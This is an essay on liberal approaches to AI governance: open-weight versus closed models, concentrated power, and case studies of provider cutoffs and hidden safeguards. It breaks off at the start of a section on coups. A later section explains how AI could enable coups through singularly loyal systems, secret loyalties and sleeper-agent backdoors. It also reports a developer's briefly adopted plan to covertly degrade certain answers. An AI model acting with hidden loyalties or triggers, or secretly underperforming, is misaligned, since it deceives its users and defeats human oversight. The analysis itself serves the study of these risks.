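# Liberal approaches to AI governance: open models, concentrated power and free institutions

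## Liberal government, concentrated power and open models

Liberal approaches to AI governance start from the old political commitment that nobody should hold power that everyone else can neither resist nor take away. Much of the debate among people who share that commitment is about whether developers should release their AI models to the public. A model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data and stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and closed if the developer keeps them and lets people use the model only through a service.

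Many liberals favour publishing model weights because it stops a few firms, or one state, from having the technology to themselves. Other liberals oppose publishing the weights of frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time. They point out that nobody can take back published weights and that a grave misuse might push governments towards surveillance and emergency powers. Both sides can legitimately appeal to freedom, because liberalism has always involved more than leaving people alone.

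### Two accounts of liberalism

"Liberal" here has its older meaning, not "left-wing". A liberal order is a society with individual rights, markets, elected government, rule of law and divided power. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), define liberalism by two sets of institutions, markets and democratic government. They include in democratic government both majoritarian institutions, such as elections, and structural ones, such as the separation of powers, which splits authority among bodies that can check one another. Rights of property, contract, speech and voting determine the details of how both sets work, and advanced liberal countries all combine them in different proportions.

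The definition deliberately leaves out any picture of the ideal society. Goldstein and Salib separate the question of which outcomes are best, on which reasonable people disagree, from the question of which institutions tend to lead to better ones. Part of their case for markets is that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is tacit. Workers and consumers could not write it down, but they reveal it when they choose among goods at given prices. Democracies can correct mistaken policies and redistribute wealth without a revolution.

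Goldstein and Salib use Marx as their historical example. He saw real trends in early industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis. Liberal countries escaped it, they argue, because property rights and free contract produced growth and democratic governments then built welfare states. That success may not fully carry over to AI, though they respond to the worry that citizens will lose their bargaining power once AI does the work.

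In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from how people with different aims treat one another. Clippy is a stock example in AI safety of a machine that wants only paperclips and turns everything into them, including people. To find out what is wrong with Clippy, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their own money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their backyards. A liberal has no more complaint against them than against stamp collectors or Mormons. The main trouble with Clippy, then, is that it kills people and takes their things, rather than its odd taste. Members of a liberal society can want different futures as long as they respect certain boundaries around one another's bodies, homes and property, and deal with each other on terms that both sides accept.

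Carlsmith concedes that these boundaries are hard to draw. It is often unclear when something becomes someone's property or how heavily others may tax it, and no boundary shields a parent who abuses a child at home. Some people will also refuse the terms altogether, and he writes that liberalism will then need "hard power to defend itself".

The two accounts differ over a case that Carlsmith raises. In it, the paperclip sect is cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and through honest trade and politics it gains more power than all other groups combined. It also respects everyone's boundaries forever. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all the resources of the future went into paperclips, but a different sort of wrong from invasion or theft. Someone who begins with institutions has a further reason to worry. Elections and separated powers work only while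 somebody can still defeat the strongest party, and here nobody can. The other groups keep their backyards because the sect stays decent. Carlsmith can stipulate this for the sake of argument, but the drafters of a constitution can't assume it. The case counts as concentration of power because a few people can impose their will on the rest without effective resistance or removal, however they gained that ability.

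### Autocracy, anarchy and the narrow corridor

Liberals disperse power for that reason, but rights also need an enforcer. If a neighbour can seize your house and no court or police force will stop him, your legal title gives you little protection. So liberals give the state the means to overpower any individual, and everyone who wants to rule then has a reason to seek control of it. Abolishing the state does not help much, since the winners of an unrestrained competition may grow strong enough to stop respecting anyone's boundaries.

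In an unpublished talk, the AI researcher Richard Ngo reportedly described a trade-off in how societies distribute power. Centralising power raises the risk of autocracy, while decentralising it raises the risk of anarchy, in which whoever is strongest locally does as he likes. On this view, much of the progress in government has come from inventions that ease the trade-off, so that a society can guard against one danger with less exposure to the other. Elections, for example, let a government hold a great deal of power while citizens keep the ability to dismiss it. Technical inventions can also ease the trade-off. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Two states could in principle use such proofs to check that each is keeping a treaty, without handing their secrets to a common authority.

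Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson examined the same problem historically in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes, and compare its power with that of society, roughly the capacity of citizens to organise and press demands. Where the state is far more powerful than society, they call it a Despotic Leviathan. Where society cannot or will not cede authority to a central state, the Leviathan is Absent. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* explains that people there are not free either, because clans, patriarchs and repressive norms tyrannise them instead. Liberty appears in the corridor between the two, under a Shackled Leviathan, a capable state that an organised society keeps within bounds.

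Staying in the narrow corridor takes continual effort. Acemoglu and Robinson compare it to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which Alice must run to stay where she is. They warn that a Shackled Leviathan can quickly turn despotic if society slackens while the state's power grows, and that the state must keep running too, in a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (2020). Entering the corridor is also slow. On their account, as summarised by MIT News, Europe stood at the entrance in 511, when the Frankish king Clovis combined Roman state structures with the norms and political institutions of the Franks, but Magna Carta came seven centuries later. In UChicago News' *New book examines why liberty blossoms in some states*, Robinson gives 1990s Russia as an example of failure, because people there thought they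 could simply set up an elaborate constitutional architecture.

The scheme is easier to illustrate than to test. One attempt, *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), places countries on the two axes of state and social power over time. The United States ends inside the corridor. China leaves it for state dominance after 1949, as does Iran after 1979, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends near the origin, at about 3.2 on both axes. Colombia, which the book classes as a "Paper Leviathan" with a weak state behind its formal institutions, comes out nearer the corridor than that label suggests. Most of this agrees with the book, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because the book and its reviews were very probably in the language models' training data.

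A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a different objection to it. The reviewer agreed that the norms that hold stateless societies together may be among the most serious arguments against anarchy, and that a limited state may be easier to control than scattered local powers, but argued that even if so, the state should not be free to grow without limit.

The corridor adds to Ngo's trade-off the idea that a government's strength relative to society matters more than its size. A government that equips itself with powerful AI can stay in the corridor only if citizens, courts, newspapers and rival firms gain comparable means. A country leaves the corridor on the other side if dangerous capabilities spread faster than its government learns to deal with them.

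### The range from closed to open

Whether outsiders gain comparable means depends on how much of a model its developer releases, and the terms "open" and "closed" are too coarse to describe this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes seven levels of access. The table uses the report's levels and examples, and adds who can inspect, modify, monitor and withdraw the model at each level.

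| Level of access | Example | Who can inspect and modify | Who can monitor use | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Flamingo (Google) | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted application | Midjourney v7 | Outsiders see only the model's outputs | The developer | The developer |
| Programming interface (API) | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Outsiders can test the model systematically and build it into products, without seeing or changing the weights | The developer | The developer |
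| API with fine-tuning | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Customers can also adjust the model's behaviour through the developer's service | The developer | The developer |
| Open weights | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Anyone can study and change the weights; training code and data usually stay private | Nobody, once users run it on their own machines | Nobody |
| Weights, code and data, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) | Anyone can also study how the developers made the model | Nobody, though a licence forbids some uses | Nobody |
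| Fully open | | Anyone, for any purpose | Nobody | Nobody |

In the first four rows, every request goes to a computer where the developer controls what runs. The developer can therefore log requests, filter answers, close the account of someone who seems to be planning a crime, or correct the model for all users at once. These measures are the developer's safeguards, along with training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, gives the customer much more control over how the model behaves, but the developer still sees the job and can reject it.

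Such control is useful only if developers exercise it. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, pointed out that a closed model loses its safety advantage without adequate monitoring. The experts found it hard to tell how often this happens, because companies monitor unevenly and disclose little about it. Liberals will also notice that a company able to spot a criminal's request can read everyone else's, and can choose whom to serve.

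With open weights, users can run a model on their own machines without sending their requests elsewhere. A hospital can keep its records to itself, an independent researcher can look for flaws, and speakers of a small language can adapt the model without asking permission. All of them start from a model whose training may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But users can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples, deleting the code that blocks certain uses, or undoing the safety training. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this, but worry about the highly motivated few and about the state of the defences, since researchers have shown that retraining can still disable safeguards. Bateman and colleagues observe that an open model does little to broaden access if it is expensive to run, whatever its licence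 permits.

People often call open-weight models "open source", but that stricter standard also requires developers to publish code and information on the training data, under a licence with few conditions. Meta's Llama models fall short of it because Meta withholds the training code and restricts use. The difference matters because open models owe some of their prestige to open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. Google and OpenAI joined the letter, but Anthropic had not signed it when Axios covered it in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Programmers can read source code and work out what a program will do. Publishing a model lets more people use and change it, but Bateman and colleagues caution that nobody can yet analyse a model that fully, even when its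 developer has published everything.

### Why release is irreversible

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no one can delete all the copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can still find a copy on another site or on somebody's hard drive. The developer of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw once for all users, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it. Products that others have built on the old version keep its flaws.

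Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee control either. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts two examples. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others whom it approved case by case, "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Within a week they had leaked, and anyone could download them from a file-sharing network. In the other case, Google researchers described a technique for imitating images but withheld the code, and one person rebuilt it within 11 days on another company's open model. Weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

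Still, a developer that withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but once they are published, neither the developer nor a later vote can withdraw them. This matters particularly to liberals, because much of their case for elections and markets is that both let people correct mistakes, as when voters dismiss a government or a legislature repeals a law.

Withholding one model, however, may only delay wider access to similar capabilities. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. During the delay, a few people have AI capabilities that others cannot use. If they used that time to entrench themselves, that too might be hard for voters to reverse.

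### Three meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies often describe wider access as "democratising" AI, but seldom make clear what they mean. Researchers are just as vague. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined how machine learning papers use the word and found that 75% never state a goal for democratisation and 59% do not say how it would come about. The goals that do appear are mainly wider access and use, especially by people without expertise.

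"Democratisation" most commonly means wide use. Journalists used the word this way when ordinary people became able to buy 3D printers. A developer can make an AI model widely available in this sense through a hosted service, without releasing the weights. Seger and colleagues point out that many people can benefit from a tool without having access to it. An AI system for drug discovery, for example, is directly useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, and others could use it to find new toxins. A society might restrict the system to a few laboratories and distribute the medicines.

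People also use the word for wide participation in development. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, with French government funding and coordination by the company Hugging Face. Publishing weights matters far more for this purpose, because outsiders cannot freely rework a model they do not have, though they also need compute, data and training.

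Collective control is a different aspiration. Here the people whom AI affects decide, through elections and legislation, a referendum or an assembly of citizens picked by lot, what developers may build and how they may release it. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that effective democratisation requires this, and they point to early experiments such as Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which brought members of the public into decisions about AI. (Seger and colleagues list the sharing of profits as one more meaning, but it has less to do with release.)

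Collective control can conflict with wide use and wide participation, because a public may vote for restrictions, as democracies have done with some medicines. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the publication of its image model by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". His own company made the decision to publish, and Seger and colleagues note that he did not say how, or by whom, such an important decision should be made. They conclude that collective control takes precedence, and advise people who only mean "available to everyone" to say "broad accessibility".

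A liberal can accept only part of that conclusion. A majority with complete control over AI could turn it against a minority or ban uses that harm nobody, and constitutional rights exist to stop majorities from doing this. Seger and colleagues include protections for individuals and minorities among democratic processes. How much a vote may decide therefore depends on what a capable model most resembles. Access to a model is close to a right if the model is like a printing press, but if it is like a dangerous pathogen, a state that lets anyone keep one has failed in its most basic duty, to protect people. Models may well differ in this respect, even when they come from the same developer.

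Any way of dividing control over the most capable AI models gives someone power that they could abuse. If developers publish the weights, no company or government has the technology to itself, but criminals and hostile states get it too, and no authority can take it back. Keeping the weights private lets whoever controls them refuse, monitor and correct uses of the model, but the rest of society then has to trust or restrain whoever has that control. The central question for a liberal society is which models developers should release, to whom and when, and what institutions are needed to prevent either release or refusal from leading to rule by a few.

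## How open weights can check the power of companies and states

The political case for publishing weights begins with the inequality between people who have a model and people who rent access to it. Howard (2023) made an early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. He argued that anyone with the full model can retrain it, study how it works and use it for any purpose, while a customer can do only what the service allows. If AI becomes very powerful, a few companies would then have more power than everyone else, including the governments that try to restrain them.

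Publishing the weights narrows this gap in several ways. Users can leave a provider. If they run the model on their own machines, nobody can withdraw or quietly alter their copy, and neither a company nor a state can see what they ask it. Outsiders can inspect and change the model, and rival firms can offer it for less. These advantages limit the power of different people and depend on different conditions, so an argument for one may not hold for another.

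### Leaving a provider

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), it appealed to programmers partly because they could choose among models from competing developers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. This left OpenAI supplying models to a competitor, since SpaceX wanted a coding tool to rival those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, according to Fortune (2026).

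On August 28, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. It proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and said Cursor would get no new models before then. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. A clause in the Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner.

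OpenAI acknowledged that its decision would be hardest on the programmers who used its models in Cursor, and they had no part in the dispute. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) listed alternatives for the programmers. They could pay OpenAI directly and enter their own access key, although this would not work for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install OpenAI's own coding extension, or switch to Claude or another model inside the editor. Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, so many users would hardly have noticed the change.

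Competition among closed developers gave them most of this protection. Cursor also had a fallback that no supplier could cancel. It had built its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, according to *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* (UA.News, citing CNBC).

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended access on November 12 and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The deal also adds OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra, and strengthens the protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI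 did not explain its change of mind.

A supplier's freedom to refuse a customer it distrusts is a liberal freedom, and OpenAI gave the longest notice its contract allowed. However, this freedom gives a supplier power over customers that depend on it. SpaceX could bargain with OpenAI more or less as an equal, but a small firm that had built its product on one closed model could not. An open-weight model limits the supplier's power over such a firm if the model does the firm's work well enough and switching is easier than giving in.

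States can still put pressure on firms that use open weights. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, and Cursor told them it would explore phasing such models out. The committees also proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts. Congress cannot delete Kimi K2.5, but such a ban could deter companies that want government business from using it.

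### Keeping a model unchanged

A provider can also change a service without switching it off. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, for its new model Claude Fable 5. In it, Anthropic announced limits on help with building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or software for large training runs. Unlike the limits on cybersecurity and biology, these would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

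Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes the passage, which lists three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and adjusting a small number of weights. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It had published the policy, but a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the model was weak, the question was bad or the company had intervened.

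After an outcry, Anthropic reversed course within two days. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and the company revised its *System Card* (2026) on June 11. Flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison wanted the company to drop it entirely.

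Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the reversal did not settle the matter, because Anthropic had "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He thinks the company has begun to see itself as governing a technology as well as building it. This goes too far as a complaint about a seller's terms, since every firm decides what to sell. The complaint is stronger if the few firms at the frontier all forbid customers to build competing models, because such terms protect those firms' position, whatever their other effects.

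People who run a downloaded model themselves do not face this problem. They can compute the file's digital fingerprint to check that it matches the version others have tested, and the developer cannot change their copy remotely. Many people, however, use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could alter a model just as Anthropic could. They are still better off than Anthropic's customers because they can take the same weights to another host.

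A downloaded copy of a model's weights also limits what a government can do through the developer. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a third-party archive of the system card, Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, and was working to restore it. If that account is right, a single order to the company interrupted the service for all its users. The same order to the developer of an open-weight model would not have disabled the copies people already had.

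### Keeping requests private

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a hypothetical dissident who needs AI to plan the next day's protest. Gladstein has worked with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists in AI tools. If the dissident uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plan is sent to the company's computers, where the company can read it, a government can request it, and a spy or disloyal employee can steal it. Gladstein cites corporate transparency reports as evidence that AI companies comply with government requests. The dissident may also be unable to sign up, because closed services generally require a card from a bank they trust. Paying by card would also tie her name to the account.

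How much danger this puts her in depends on how much power her government has over the company. The government may need the spy to get her conversation, unless it can shut down the company's local business, in which case it may only have to ask.

If she runs an open-weight model on the laptop instead, the names, routes and meeting times stay on her machine while she plans, and the AI company has no record to hand over. But police who seize the laptop, or who have already put spyware on it, can still read her plans. Her messages to other protesters travel over ordinary networks, and an assistant that searches the web for her leaves traces there too.

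Gladstein is also less confident about the technology than his story suggests. He writes that local AI is "still in the early stages", and that models small enough for a phone are not powerful enough for the agents activists need. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, rather than only answering questions. A laptop can run a larger model than a phone, so the story may well hold for a dissident with a laptop who needs a timetable, a leaflet and a translation. It is less likely to hold for someone who has only a phone, or who wants help from agents, which Gladstein finds most exciting. Activists have used agents to build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

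A dissident who runs an open-weight model on her own computer has to trust fewer strangers. Gladstein calls open weights the only way for her to use AI without leaking information to the regime, but that overlooks methods for computing privately on other people's machines. The privacy of local use also protects a gang planning a robbery, so it worries people who otherwise share his aims.

Businesses also have more ordinary reasons to protect their data. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks calls a closed provider's promises of privacy and access "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with the technical assurance of running the model oneself. The phrase recalls James Madison's 1788 warning that "parchment barriers" would not hold back an ambitious branch of government.

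### Inspecting and changing a model

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight models in late 2024 and early 2025, people quickly found that the models avoided topics the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. *Open vs. Closed* (Stanley, 2025) recounts how the search company Perplexity then retrained one of them, R1, to remove the censorship. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, is unsure how thorough such repairs are. If the developers trained a model not to discuss something it had learned, further training may reverse that, but there may be little to recover if they left the subject out of the training data.

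Here open weights limit the power of a developer, or of the state behind it, over what people read and believe. Anyone could discover the censorship without the weights by asking about Tiananmen, and outsiders can question a closed model in the same way. But the weights help with better-hidden faults, such as backdoors, and they let someone other than the developer repair the model. The developer of a closed model can also fix such flaws, and public anger sometimes makes it do so, as Anthropic's reversal showed. Stanley therefore goes too far in writing that with a closed model "nobody has even a chance" of fixing them.

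Publishing only the weights also leaves much hidden. Stanley considers a model fully open if other researchers could repeat the training and get roughly the same model. DeepSeek published its weights and detailed accounts of its methods but not its data, so outsiders cannot directly check what it left out. A published model protects the public only if someone with the skill and hardware examines it.

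Brooks puts more emphasis on modification. A hospital or a law office knows better than a developer what it needs from a model, and if it has the weights, it can retrain the model to meet those needs. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of the French company Mistral's models. These numbers are good evidence that many people adapt models when they don't need permission, but they are little evidence of how many of the variants anyone uses.

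### Competing on price

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with suitable hardware can sell access to the model, provided the licence allows it. Competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, and closed developers then struggle to charge much more for work that the open model does equally well. Customers can therefore benefit even if they never use an open model. The House committees reported that cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance were drawing American firms to Chinese models. They judged that the United States had no open model with the price and performance that customers wanted.

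Somebody still has to pay to train open models. Brooks concedes that if progress depends on sheer scale, only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models. Of those firms, perhaps only those with other profitable businesses will give models away, possibly for a limited time or under restrictive licences.

Reflection, an American start-up that develops open models, depends on a competitor for computing hardware. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), it agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business, which makes the competing model Grok, $150 million a month for hardware from July 2026 through 2029, or about $6.3 billion. After the first three months, either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, only two weeks more than OpenAI gave Cursor. If SpaceX ended the deal, people could keep using the models Reflection had already published, but Reflection would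 need other hardware to train the next one.

### Which advantages need an open frontier model

Brooks noticed in 2025 that American developers were converging on a compromise of publishing models somewhat behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released its open GPT-OSS two days before the more capable GPT-5, and Meta, which had long championed open models, suggested that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. Whether liberals should accept this compromise depends on how many of the advantages of open weights it preserves, and on how far contracts and laws can make up for those it loses.

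| Advantage | When an older or smaller open model is enough | What contract or law can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a provider | For routine work, but not for firms that lose customers by falling behind | Require long notice and help with switching |
| An unchanged model | When the user values stability over the newest abilities | Oblige providers to announce changes and keep old versions running for a set time |
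| Privacy | When the model fits the user's own hardware and can do the task | Forbid companies to keep or share requests, where courts are independent |
| Inspection and change | For general research and for repairing that model, but not for finding faults in the newest ones | Give auditors access to closed models, though outsiders still could not repair them |
| Lower prices | For tasks that the older model does well | Punish price-fixing and abuse of a monopoly, though this does not create a rival |

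Contracts and privacy laws only work if courts enforce them. A company in California can sue a provider that misuses its files, but Gladstein's dissident has no such remedy against her own police. For her, a legal promise is a poor substitute for a model on her own machine. That model only has to run on her laptop and do what she needs, so she would gain more from better small models than from the release of a frontier model that only a data centre can run.

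Only part of Stanley's argument requires frontier models to be open. He hopes expertise will spread, so that many groups can build models and no company or country dominates the technology. Published methods matter more for that than the newest weights. But he also argues that openness becomes more vital as a few models become dominant, and people cannot find the faults of a dominant model by examining a different one.

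Brooks argues that if useful applications require frontier models, open alternatives must be equally capable, or workers, small businesses and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". He calls this digital feudalism. The comparison fits users who have no alternative. That may include a security firm whose opponents use the newest models, but not a shop that can do its accounts with a year-old open model.

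Brooks would permit open release by default and restrict it only when a model poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. If necessary, he would also require independent evaluation beforehand. He based this default partly on his judgement that the best models of August 2025 gave bad actors only negligible advantages, so his case weakens if newer models give them more.

Howard's whole argument is about the most capable AI models. He argues that if AI progress levels off, licensing does only modest harm, by protecting established firms. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would leave it to those rich enough to train their own models or unscrupulous enough to steal one, and would mainly exclude honest people. Releasing weaker models openly would not resolve this concern, because it is about the gap between the best models and those available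 to everyone else.

Howard wants governments to regulate the use of AI rather than license its development. Governments would hold people liable for the harm they do with AI, require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories. Regulating use is hard to combine with the privacy Gladstein wants, because officials cannot police uses they cannot see. They would have to protect the targets or punish people afterwards, and punishment would come too late for the worst harms.

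If weights are as easy to steal as Howard believes, the companies' monopoly is less secure than he fears, which partly weakens his case, though ordinary citizens would still lack access. Publishing a model also gives everyone the same weights but not the same hardware to run them on. Release would therefore close the gap that troubles Howard only to the extent that the holders' power comes from the model rather than from their hardware.

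## How exclusive control of AI could defeat checks and balances

Howard worries that AI companies could become more powerful than governments. But a company has no army, police or courts, and even a president who commands an army depends on soldiers who may refuse an illegal order. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a very small group, or even one person, might still seize power by using AI in place of human supporters. They worry most about leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

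Their argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered such AI far beyond existing systems, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Why rulers have needed other people

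Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than comply, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. A third official carried out the order, but by then the refusals had made it a public scandal. Refusal can protect people even when it fails to stop an order, because it delays the order and warns others.

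Coup plotters need little active help if nobody resists them. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and the ten who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers dread fighting one another and want to be on the winning side, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them, which becomes true if nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can prevail over the rest if the rest do not know that they agree with one another.

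Governing takes far more people than seizing power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one. With sufficiently capable AI, a ruler could replace anyone who stopped cooperating, including the allies who had helped him to power. Strikes would then put little pressure on him. Constitutional checks would weaken too, because courts have no troops and rely on officials to carry out their rulings and on soldiers to refuse to help a president defy them.

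### Three ways to do without them

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make a coup easier. One is a workforce of AI systems that are singularly loyal, meaning they obey one person or a small group. Such a workforce could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, a company trains AI systems that work as engineers to follow any legal instruction, because the managers think further ethical limits would reduce productivity. Those systems would also follow legal instructions that help prepare a coup. Even well-meaning developers would find it hard to specify better rules, because laws, orders and moral norms conflict. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about which order is lawful.

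An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, meaning that it appears to serve its users or the public but works for someone else. This is harder to create than an ordinary backdoor, which makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs, because the system must pursue its master's interests flexibly in situations nobody foresaw. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a trained behaviour until a particular cue appears. Davidson and colleagues cite these as proof of concept, but they judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that putting a true secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult.

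Exclusive access means that a few people have decisive capabilities that nobody else can use. Training costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, or a government may merge them into one project. Access may narrow further inside each company, because managers can exempt themselves from restrictions on dangerous capabilities. Caution about misuse also narrows access. According to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers in September 2026. This makes cybercrime harder, but it also leaves few outsiders able to match the company's capabilities.

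### How automated research could widen a small lead

A company that is slightly ahead today cannot easily extend its lead, because its rivals employ equally good researchers. That could change if AI did the research. The company with the best model would also have the best researcher, and could run as many copies of it as its hardware allowed. Those copies would build a better model, which would then do better research, while a rival a few months behind would start each round with a weaker model.

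Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have hardware that performs about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI, each working around the clock. They also cite a forthcoming estimate by Davidson of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation of AI research, better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, from ChatGPT. The 40% is Davidson's judgement about a process that nobody has yet observed.

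The laboratories report that part of this process has begun. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

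Outside evidence is less impressive. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the intern completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat.

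These findings are compatible, because the laboratories mostly measure how much of the work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. If people still choose the questions and judge the answers, they limit the pace of research and continue to see what the company is doing.

Some forces work against concentration. Davidson and colleagues note that the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold each year, but the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold. Poorer groups can therefore often reproduce a frontier capability one or two years later. A dataset from the research group Epoch AI lists four developers of the most expensive models to train in the two decades to 2020, and over twenty since. Davidson and colleagues still expect the number of frontier developers to fall. They cite rising costs, government-led mergers and the possibility that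 the first company to automate its research will quickly leave its competitors far behind.

### A coup by the head of a company

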